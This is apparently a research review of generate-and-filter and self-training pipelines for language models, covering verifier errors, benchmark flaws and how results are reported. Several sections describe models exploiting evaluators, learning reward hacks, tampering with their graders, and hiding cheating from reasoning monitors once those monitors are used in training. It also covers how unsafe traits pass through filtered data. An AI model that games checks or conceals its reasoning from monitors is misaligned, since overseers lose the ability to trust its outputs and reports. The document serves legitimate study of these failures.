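Selecting hard on a flawed score can cause over-optimisation in any pipeline, but a loop can find flaws that one round of sampling almost never would. Suppose a program needs three particular edits to exploit a gap in the evaluator, and each has a 1% chance of turning up. In one round, about one candidate in a million has all three. If each edit raises the score a little, a loop keeps the first, builds on it, and needs about 300 attempts on average. Real improvements accumulate in the same way. The program behind AlphaEvolve's matrix results took 15 rounds of edits.

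Georgiev and colleagues saw this happen and call it a "cheating phenomenon". It occurred when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at selected points. For example, if a function must never be negative and the evaluator tests it at 1,000 points, the loop can get a better score from a function that dips below zero between those points. It also occurred when the evaluator relied on answers from a cheap, unreliable language model.

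*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage using separate public and private tests. The study recorded 121 runs of four open systems similar to AlphaEvolve, with 100 rounds per run. Some of the tasks came from AtCoder programming contests in which programs compete for the highest score. The loop had access only to the public tests. On the contest problem ahc024, the public score of ShinkaEvolve's best program rose during the run while its rating on the private tests fell by 1,610 points. On the same problem, OpenEvolve, another of the four systems, gained 1,606 points on the private tests.

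These are single runs, and the ratings don't show what in the code caused the fall. But across 30 combinations of system and problem, two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems.

This doesn't seem to require long chains of edits. On the contest problems, the best program was typically only four edits away from the starting one, and most of the rounds went into unproductive branches. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

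Designers can close some gaps in advance. When AlphaEvolve searches for matrix methods, the evaluator rounds every number to the nearest whole or half, so a method that is only approximately right gets no credit. Adding a different kind of check after the loop is safer. For one construction in finite geometry, Georgiev and colleagues had one AI system write a proof that it worked and another translate the proof into Lean.

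Reports differ on how much work it takes to build a good evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studies people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. Both could be true, since many scientific goals lack the nearly complete scoring rule that comes with a well-posed mathematical problem.

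### Repair instead of ranking

AlphaEvolve's prompts show the generator how earlier programs scored. A verifier that writes out its reasons can offer more than a score, because it may have found the exact line that is wrong. Most pipelines use this analysis to rank the candidates and then discard it. Tomihari and Ichikawa feed it back to the generator in a method they call Verify–Repair–Reselect:

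1. The model lists what a correct answer must satisfy, before it sees any candidates.
2. It judges whether each candidate meets, violates or leaves open each requirement, and picks a winner.
3. If no candidate scores at least 0.5, or if three or more judgements remain open, it writes three new candidates. One repairs the winner, one repairs the runner-up and one tries a new approach.
4. It removes invalid answers and duplicates, then chooses between the original winner and the new candidates.

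The generator's prompts include a warning that the reported faults may not be real. The original winner also stays in the final choice, so the pipeline can still select it if the repaired versions are worse.

The researchers compared repair with LLM-as-a-Verifier, which only ranks candidates, on the same starting pools. They tested two open models, each of which did all the jobs itself, on eight benchmarks. Repair was better in nine of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, equal in four and worse in three. Most differences were about a percentage point or less, and the researchers did not repeat the runs to check how much was due to chance.

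The results on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems, are more informative.

| | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the starting pool held a correct program | 938 | 840 |
| Solved by ranking alone | 924 | 829 |
| Solved with repair | 938 | 839 |
| Solved with repair although the whole pool was wrong | 18 | 7 |

With Gemma, repair solved 18 of the 117 problems that ranking could not have solved because the starting pool held no correct program. It also submitted a wrong program on 18 problems where the pool did hold a correct one, so its total equaled the starting pool's coverage.

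It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the verifier's findings, because the repair method also had up to three extra candidates and a different way of choosing among candidates. A fairer test would give the ranking method three more ordinary candidates, or have the generator write repairs without access to the criticism.

Repair also depends on the verifier detecting the error. If a wrong program gets a high score and few judgements remain open, the pipeline submits it without generating the alternatives.

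## What happens when selected outputs become training data?

When a pipeline trains its generator on the outputs it selects, the verifier's errors also affect later candidates. Repeating this loop can make some of those errors almost harmless and others far worse.

### The basic loop

1. The generator writes several candidates for each task.
2. A verifier accepts some of them.
3. The developers train the generator further on the accepted ones.
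4. The new generator writes the next candidates, and the loop repeats.

Training on selected outputs is older than today's language models. In 2017, Thomas Anthony and colleagues introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. A slow search found good moves, a neural network learned to imitate them, and the improved network guided the next search. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues applied a similar loop to written reasoning. Their method, STaR, kept reasoning that led to right answers as training data. When the model got a question wrong, it tried again with the answer as a hint.

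One pass through the first three steps is now called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) documents a recent recipe for a recommendation model. The model reads a list of items, reasons about them in writing and puts the list in a new order. It writes eight responses per prompt without knowing which item the user chose. A program goes through them in order and keeps the first one that meets all these conditions:

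- The response finishes its reasoning, and the reasoning isn't empty.
- The answer is a valid list in a new order.
- The item the user chose comes first.

The program kept one response each for 1,940 prompts (32.33%) with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and for 1,912 (31.87%) with an 8-billion-parameter model. In both cases, it kept no response for more than two thirds of the prompts.

The prompts missing from the training set are mostly the hard ones. In eight tries at a prompt, a generator has a 99.6% chance of producing at least one correct candidate if its success rate on that prompt is 50%, but only a 7.7% chance if its success rate is 1%. The training set therefore contains too many prompts that the generator can already answer correctly.

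*MMFineReason* (2026), which describes an open dataset of image-and-text problems, corrects for this with a difficulty filter. Its first filters remove about 1.2% of the data for length and format, then roughly 20% for faulty reasoning. The difficulty filter then keeps only problems that a mid-sized model consistently fails. It can keep these problems because another model wrote the solutions.

Some filters remove almost nothing. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) generates five pieces of reasoning per example and keeps the example only if at least one improves the model's prediction. This rule rejected 2.4% to 3.2% of examples and barely helped by itself. Most of the gain came from ranking the five and training on the best.

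### Learning from rejected candidates

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning throws away wrong candidates. Reinforcement learning uses them too, by making accepted candidates more likely and rejected ones less likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the generator writes a group of candidates for one task and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Each candidate then gets an advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes towards or away from it:

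advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If the verifier accepts two of eight candidates, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted candidate has an advantage of about +1.7, and each rejected one about −0.6. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, ran into this problem with OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on school-maths questions. With a plain instruction, 0.08% of the model's answers were correct, so 99.4% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct answer. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 18.3%, at which about 80% of groups would contain at least one.

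Reinforcement learning uses a different procedure, but Dorner and colleagues prove that the best policy it can find approaches rejection sampling as the penalty for moving away from the original generator shrinks to zero.

### The same faulty verifier, used twice

Hou then used one faulty verifier both to select answers and to train the model. The original verifier compares each answer with the answer key. Hou degraded it either by flipping a fixed share of its verdicts at random or by having it check only the format of the response.

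For selection, the untrained model answered each of 512 questions 32 times, and the pipeline submitted the highest-scoring answer to each. For training, Hou trained the model for 80 steps with GRPO, then used the accurate verifier to test it on 1,319 questions, with one answer per question. The table gives two results when Hou repeated the training with a different random seed. The attainable gain is the improvement that the accurate verifier produced.

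| Verifier | Accuracy with selection | Share of attainable gain | Accuracy after training | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | – | 18.3% | – |
| Accurate | 77.2% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% | 42.1%, 45.9% | 91%, 106% |
| Format check only | 21.3% | under 1% | 26.0%, 22.5% | 30%, 16% |

When 10% of verdicts were flipped, selection kept 57% of its attainable gain, while training had no measurable loss. With 30% flipped, selection kept 14%. An infrastructure failure prevented the usual test of training at that level, but the two training runs had kept 61% and 83% on a separate set of questions after 60 steps.

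Best-of-N submits only one candidate, which may be one the verifier wrongly accepted, but training averages over many verdicts. In 80 steps, the verifier grades 20,480 answers and misgrades about 2,000. Correct answers still receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so most of the errors cancel out.

In an idealised loop, the generator reproduces the accepted candidates in the same proportions after each round. With 10% of verdicts flipped, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine. Starting from 20%, accuracy rises to 69% after one round, 95% after two and 99.5% after three. Best-of-N gets only the first improvement, to 69%, however many candidates it draws.

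Hou also argues that GRPO fully cancels the smaller gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers, because it divides by the standard deviation. This isn't quite right, because each reward is still 0 or 1 and so the standard deviation doesn't shrink along with the gap. For a large group with p = 0.2, it rises from 0.40 to 0.44, and the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers falls from 2.5 to 1.8. The optimiser, the algorithm that turns advantages into changes to the model, adjusts its step size and may make up for some of this fall.

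Selection can also average out the verifier's errors if it uses a vote among the accepted candidates. With p = 0.2 and 32 candidates, the faulty verifier accepts about six correct answers and between two and three wrong ones. The wrong answers may also differ from each other, so the vote would usually be right. Hou tested voting only without a verifier, where it scored 45.5%, so the experiment compares training with best-of-N rather than with every kind of selection.

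The percentages also don't show how much each method could gain. Selection could add at most 56 percentage points and training at most 26. Selection added 32 points even with 10% of verdicts flipped, although it used a different set of questions from training.

This is a small study. Hou trained with the accurate verifier only once, so chance could have affected the figure that all the training percentages depend on. Some runs were still improving when they stopped.

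Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that verifier errors reduced a larger model's performance only slightly. They trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. Inverting the test results for a random 10% of programs lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. The untrained model scored 0.487, so training with the inverted results kept 91% of the gain, the same share as in the worse of Hou's two runs.

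When Plesner and colleagues instead inverted the results for every program in 10% of groups, the best score was 0.891. Inverting a whole group exactly reverses its advantages, so on average those groups cancel the effect of another 10%, leaving 80% of the correct training signal.

Models differ in how much random error in rewards they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* reports that flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% were flipped.

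### Errors that training learns to exploit

Hou's format check makes a different kind of error. It accepts any answer in the right format, even a wrong one, so the model can learn to produce what the check accepts. By the end of training, 97% of responses had the right format, and the model was getting close to the maximum reward.

In the idealised loop, even a rare exploit can eventually dominate the generator's outputs. Suppose 1% of the outputs contain a phrase that makes the verifier accept any answer, and all of these answers are wrong. As before, the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of the other wrong answers.

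| Rounds of training | Accuracy with random errors only | Accuracy with the exploit | Share of outputs using the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 69% | 67% | 4% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 93% | 6% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 87% | 13% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 46% | 54% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 9% | 91% |

The exploit becomes more common because it always passes the filter, while correct answers pass only 90% of the time. Its growth has little effect in the first few rounds because ordinary mistakes disappear much faster than the exploit spreads. Good early results are therefore weak evidence of how later rounds will go, as with over-optimisation in a growing pool.

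In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added deliberate flaws to an accurate verifier and used it to train two open models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In some runs, the verifier accepted any response that contained a particular word.

*Checking the Checkers* reports 85.6% accuracy for a model trained with an accurate verifier, 64.3% when the verifier rewarded responses containing the word "Certainly", and 0.6% when the word was "python". In the "Certainly" runs, the model began with that word and then mostly did the sum properly. In the "python" runs, it wrote code and made up the result. Once nearly every response contains the rewarded word, nearly all of them get the same reward and learning stops. Accuracy then depends on the behaviour the model has picked up along with the word.

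Egashira and colleagues found that two things help predict the damage: how often the pattern appears before training, and whether responses containing it are more or less accurate than average. A common pattern that goes with wrong answers leads to collapse, while a rare one usually disappears because accurate rewards discourage it before it can spread.

The verifier's initial false-acceptance rate is a poor guide to how well the trained models will perform. In one experiment, the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and the models' accuracy levelled off below its normal maximum. When the verifier accepted errors in only one direction, it initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but the trained models did worse, probably because they learned to err in that direction.

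Wrong rejections did less damage. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, which a developer wouldn't want, but its accuracy on the sums then recovered.

Using the accurate verifier for some steps also helped. Using it for one step in ten was enough to fix most of the damage in runs that had levelled off, but preventing collapse took one step in two.

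Real verifiers can fail in the same way. *Checking the Checkers* describes an AI judge that tended to accept stock openings. Eventually, 94% of the outputs from the model trained with it were just "Thought Process:". But not every gap in a verifier leads to this. In another experiment, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward without changing accuracy on separate tests, and wrong acceptances did not increase over 800 steps.

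A model can also learn an exploit from its training data. Researchers trained six models on solutions written by other models, and 1.2% of those solutions cheated the tests. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six models began cheating within 100 steps and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the solutions by whether they worked, rather than whether they passed the tests, prevented this.

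### What a filter can't remove

A filter can remove a solution that cheats, but some traits leave no sign in any single output. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, explain the standard experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
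2. They discard every output that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining sequences.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

None of the number sequences is wrong, so a filter that examines one output at a time has no basis for rejecting any of them. The teacher's preference shows up only as small changes in how often it writes certain numbers. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation that, if the teacher and student start with the same parameters, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs either moves the student closer to the teacher or leaves the distance between them unchanged.

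Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison, tuning the learning rate separately for each size, and found that the smallest LoRA add-ons transmitted the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose parameters were all trained. But with 500,000 sequences, training all the parameters also transmitted the preference strongly, so the effect doesn't require LoRA.

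Nief and colleagues raise another, stronger objection. In one of their experiments, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with the same standing instructions used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with no instructions, compared with 8.9% before training. Feng and colleagues kept the instructions the same in training and testing, so their results don't establish how far these traits spread.

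Training on more of a teacher model's outputs can transfer its hidden traits to the student more strongly. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, gave teachers a preference for one of 16 animals. With 1,000 training examples, the intended animal stood out from the alternatives in two of the 16 cases, and with 40,000 it did so in 14. They also used a teacher with malicious instructions. AI judges rated 10.7% of its student's answers unsafe after training on 10,000 filtered examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. An audit of a student trained on a small sample could therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale.

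A more careful filter may not reduce the transfer of unsafe behaviour through training data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), an AI auditor checked 1,200 records of agents' work that had already passed a keyword filter and removed one. Transfer averaged 41.8% with the auditor and 35.5% without it, but the runs varied too much for the increase to mean much.

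Transfer through training data also has limits. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) finds that transfer is much weaker between different models. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) finds that hidden triggers that make a model refuse requests transfer only weakly through its written outputs.

When a model trains on its own outputs, though, the teacher and student always share a starting point. Even restarting from an earlier version might not remove an unwanted trait. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for robots and other physical agents. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, then had it write four pieces of reasoning per question. They used the examples that passed three filters, about a million, to train a copy saved before the reinforcement learning. If the first round of reinforcement learning had given the model a bad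 habit, the filtered examples could in principle pass it to that earlier copy. The experiments on subliminal learning mostly used traits that researchers had added on purpose, so they don't show how likely this is.

### Loss of variety

Repeated selection also narrows what a generator produces. Suppose a generator solves a problem by a common method in 18% of its candidates and by a rare method in 2%. In a pool of eight, there is an 85% chance that no candidate uses the rare method. If the pipeline keeps one correct solution, that solution will use the common method nine times out of ten. After training on it, the generator is likely to use the rare method even less often.

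Training on selected outputs can raise accuracy on a single try while lowering coverage. Suppose a generator has a 20% chance of solving each of ten questions, so its coverage with 16 candidates is 97%. After training, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Its accuracy has tripled to 60%, but its coverage has fallen to 60%, and drawing more candidates no longer helps.

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) cites earlier work that found this pattern in reinforcement learning with a verifier, although long training can partly expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Checking the Checkers* reports a severe case in which three models trained on rewards they generated themselves. Together they lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%. Their average accuracy on a single try still held steady or rose because they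 solved the remaining problems more reliably.

Hou measured the narrowing in a 200-step training run. The model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.72 to about 0.11 in the first 120 steps. Accuracy kept improving after that, so low entropy alone didn't mean training had failed.

Counting different words can miss a loss of variety in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that variety of wording often stayed the same or increased while variety of meaning fell. Easy tasks with one dominant approach lost the most. Reinforcement learning wasn't the main cause there; it made the wording more uniform but slightly broadened the content.

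Over many rounds of training, rare outputs can disappear. *No Model Required* (2026) reviews studies in which models trained repeatedly on their own text produced less varied output each time. One study found that the decline was proportional to the share of synthetic data. Another found that the decline continued without limit unless the training data also included real text.

Mixing in real data is therefore one remedy. Another is to train a fresh model on the best outputs collected so far, as *Do not be greedy, Think Twice* (2026) does after its last round. This discards the changes that built up in the old model's parameters, but the new model still learns from the narrowed generator's outputs.

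### Training on a warning signal

Developers also monitor models for unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on tests. They may use a classifier to flag suspicious outputs, or read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If they then use these checks to filter the training data, the behaviour may become rarer, but the checks become less reliable.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs involve cheating. The monitor flags the 80 in which the cheating is obvious and misses the 20 in which it is subtle. The developers then train on the 920 unflagged outputs. If the new model reproduces them in the same proportions, it cheats 2.2% of the time instead of 10%, but the monitor now catches none of the cheating, down from 80%. The lack of flags would look like success even though some cheating remained.

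Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it rewards any change that avoids a flag. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can increase its reward by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and the second may be easier to learn. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the direct incentive to leave the shortcut out of the reasoning, but training on answers alone can still change the reasoning because the same parameters produce both.

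Developers commonly filter reasoning for quality, as in *MMFineReason*. Removing faulty reasoning may produce better training examples, but the more developers select for reasoning that looks sound, the less they can infer from its apparent soundness about how the model reached its answer.

Using a warning signal in training can still be worthwhile. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that had learned to cheat by tampering with its evaluator. Researchers found a pattern in its internal states that accompanied shortcuts, and reduced the reward for outputs that showed it. The cheating rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems the model solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

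The rise in solved problems is better evidence than a fall in the signal, because the model could have lowered the signal by learning to cheat without producing the same pattern. A developer who trains on one warning signal therefore needs another that is kept out of training. In a separate experiment in the same review, an AI agent audited training runs without access to the judge and identified all six in which the model had learned to exploit the judge.

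## When do reported results mislead?

A correct score can still mislead if readers think it measures something else. This happens easily with generate-and-filter pipelines because one score can depend on the generator, the selector, the tests and the number of attempts.

### Coverage presented as accuracy

Emadi (2026) points out in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that many studies report coverage, although a user receives only one answer and needs to know how often it is correct.

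*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about long videos, shows that the two figures can be far apart. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that can read images, answered 1,837 multiple-choice questions from the Video-Holmes benchmark eight times each.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single candidate | 55.6% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 58.9% |
| Accuracy with the best verifier | 62.0% |
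| Coverage | 78.8% |

With 16 candidates, coverage rose to 82.5%, but the vote was still right only 59.0% of the time.

Coverage is especially easy to inflate on multiple-choice questions. The questions here have six options, so random guessing would be right 17% of the time. It would reach 77% coverage with eight guesses and 95% with 16, which is higher than Qwen's. Some of the correct candidates in Qwen's pool are therefore probably lucky guesses.

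Coverage describes what a user gets if the pipeline has a check that reliably finds the correct candidate, such as a proof checker with a trusted statement. A study without such a check can still produce misleading figures by using the answer key during the experiment, since a deployed system has no answer key. Emadi gives the example of using the key to sort questions by difficulty and decide how much compute each one gets.

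### A verifier that solves the question itself

The best verifier on Video-Holmes was GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It looked at frames from the video, saw the eight candidates and picked an answer. But a model that can see the video can also answer the question by itself, so its 62.0% doesn't show how well it selects. *Selecting or Solving?* uses two controls to separate selecting from solving:

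- **Strict scoring** gives credit only if the verifier's answer is correct and at least one candidate gave it. The usual scoring accepts any correct answer, even one that isn't in the pool.
- **The Selection Increment** is the verifier's accuracy with the candidates minus its accuracy on the same questions without them.

The researchers tried five verifiers on the same pool, with the usual scoring.

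| Verifier | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with candidates | Selection Increment | Compared with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.7% | 56.4% | +28.7 | −2.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | +17.6 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | +10.9 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |

Verifiers that were worse at answering alone gained more from the candidates, but only GPT-5.6 Sol beat the vote. A large increment therefore doesn't show that a verifier selects well. Picking a candidate at random would be right 55.6% of the time, and Phi-3.5-Vision did worse than that despite its increment of 19 points. A program that guessed when alone and picked a random candidate when given a pool would have an increment of 39 points, higher than any verifier's.

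Part of Phi-3.5-Vision's problem was a bias toward early answer options. On EgoSchema, another video benchmark, it chose option A up to 28% of the time, although A was correct 20% of the time.

Qwen's increment is too high for another reason. It was right 55.6% of the time as the generator, so 27.7% is far below what it can do. The researchers had limited its responses to 1,024 tokens, which often cut off its answer when it worked alone. When they raised the limit and repeated the selection test, its accuracy was almost identical to the vote's.

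Strict scoring cut GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the vote from 3.1 points to 1.8. *Selecting or Solving?* treats the smaller lead as not established because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

On TempCompass, a third benchmark, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was right 87.2% of the time as a verifier, compared with 79.2% for the vote. This gain doesn't show that Muse selected well, because it was right 88.3% of the time without the candidates. The pipeline generated eight answers per question and was slightly less accurate than Muse alone. With strict scoring, the pipeline's accuracy was 83.3%, so about half of the gain over the vote came from correct answers that weren't in the pool.

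Neither strong verifier helped on every benchmark. On VRBench, where the vote was already right 91% of the time, both made the result worse. On MLVU-Test, where the vote was right 73% of the time, neither made a clear difference, and the researchers can't explain why. All five benchmarks use multiple-choice questions about videos, so the results may not carry over to programs or proofs.

### Flawed tests

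An experiment can compare selectors fairly and still measure accuracy wrongly if the tests used to check candidates are flawed. SWE-bench Verified was meant to avoid this problem. To build it, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 software issues in 2024 and kept 500.

In 2026, the company checked the set again. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, of the following kinds:

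- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct patch with a different name for the function fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't ask for. One SymPy patch had fixed three issues, and the benchmark describes only one of them but tests all three.
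- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI's audit found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed. The true share could still be higher than 16%, since this audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Choosing problems by failure is a good way to find tests that reject correct patches, but it is a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones, because models pass those easily.

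A correct patch that fails a flawed test counts as a generator failure, so the R2E-Gym agent's true coverage may be higher than 64.4%. Some of the 26 issues that none of 175 agent systems solved may also be impossible to solve fairly. Drawing more candidates can raise the score on such issues just because one happens to use the name the tests require.

A model's training data can also include a name that the tests require but the task doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

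OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. In the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and only those got a detailed review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

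The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even if that model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 tasks that the agents judged broken, or at least 105 by the engineers' judgment. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. Copying may explain other passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

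The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag could contain more flaws. OpenAI also sells models that these benchmarks rank, so independent checks matter. The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports that one person's audit of the whole set found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This range is roughly consistent with OpenAI's estimate, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

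### Successes without the failures

In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives the cost of the tokens needed to find them as roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) took to mean $2,000 per problem. Willison noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. Readers can't calculate a success rate without that number.

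*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark from which a success rate does follow. Bloom runs a website that collects the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

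The researchers also made extra attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all its attempts, it solved five conjectures.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures it solved. They included 172 failed attempts on 56 other conjectures. Someone who counted only the cheapest success for each solved conjecture could truthfully announce that Astra solved five famous problems for $1,586.

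A proof checker made the selection here, so a pipeline with all those attempts would have delivered five out of 68. Comparing that result with a score from a single attempt would be a mistake. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns twice that the extra attempts don't count towards the benchmark score. Those attempts still show that Astra could solve conjectures 74 and 126 reliably but needed some luck with 548 and 571.

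Even a careful report can get costs wrong. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the test ran, so the researchers used a cheaper model's prices. Attempts meant to stop at $300 used $545 to $572. One of the overspending attempts solved conjecture 1 for $405, and the researchers left it out of the score. They put the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which appears to count each failure at $300. At the real prices, the run probably cost $36,000 to $38,000.

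By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large release of mathematics by OpenAI that month. The 17 solutions came from many efforts with different budgets, so they don't give a success rate for any one system.

### What a formal check certifies

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. This time it also disclosed how many problems it had tried. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one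 problem, and the problems without published results took as long, the total is about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per published group.

The manuscripts had not all passed the same checks. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and said some results without a Lean proof could be wrong.

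SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that even when a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician must confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, (n − 5) + 5 = n for every number n. But in Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so if n is 3, the left side is 0 + 5 = 5. A translation that overlooks this would turn a true statement into a false one, and Lean would accept a disproof of the false version.

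The original problem can also be ambiguous. Some problems ask about the density of a set of whole numbers, meaning the share of the numbers up to N that belong to it as N grows. For some sets, this share never settles. For example, numbers with an odd number of digits make up 91% of the numbers up to 999, 9% of those up to 9,999 and 91% of those up to 99,999. The upper density is the highest level that the share keeps returning to, and the lower density is the lowest.

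A headline that an AI system had "solved Erdős problem 741" would hide that the answer to one part of the problem depends on which type of density is used. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an earlier AI system disproved the version with an exact density and proved the version with upper density, while the version with lower density is still open.

Adamczewski and Bloom fix each statement in their own benchmark in advance and use a checker called Comparator. It rejects a proof if the model has changed the statement, redefined a term in it or added an axiom. The fixed statements could still be wrong. AI wrote 18 of the 68. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI said when it announced the benchmark that errors might remain.

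A formal check also doesn't show that a result is new. OpenAI's ten August results all had Lean proofs, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* cites a Retraction Watch report that OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the errors, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found them in an internal audit.

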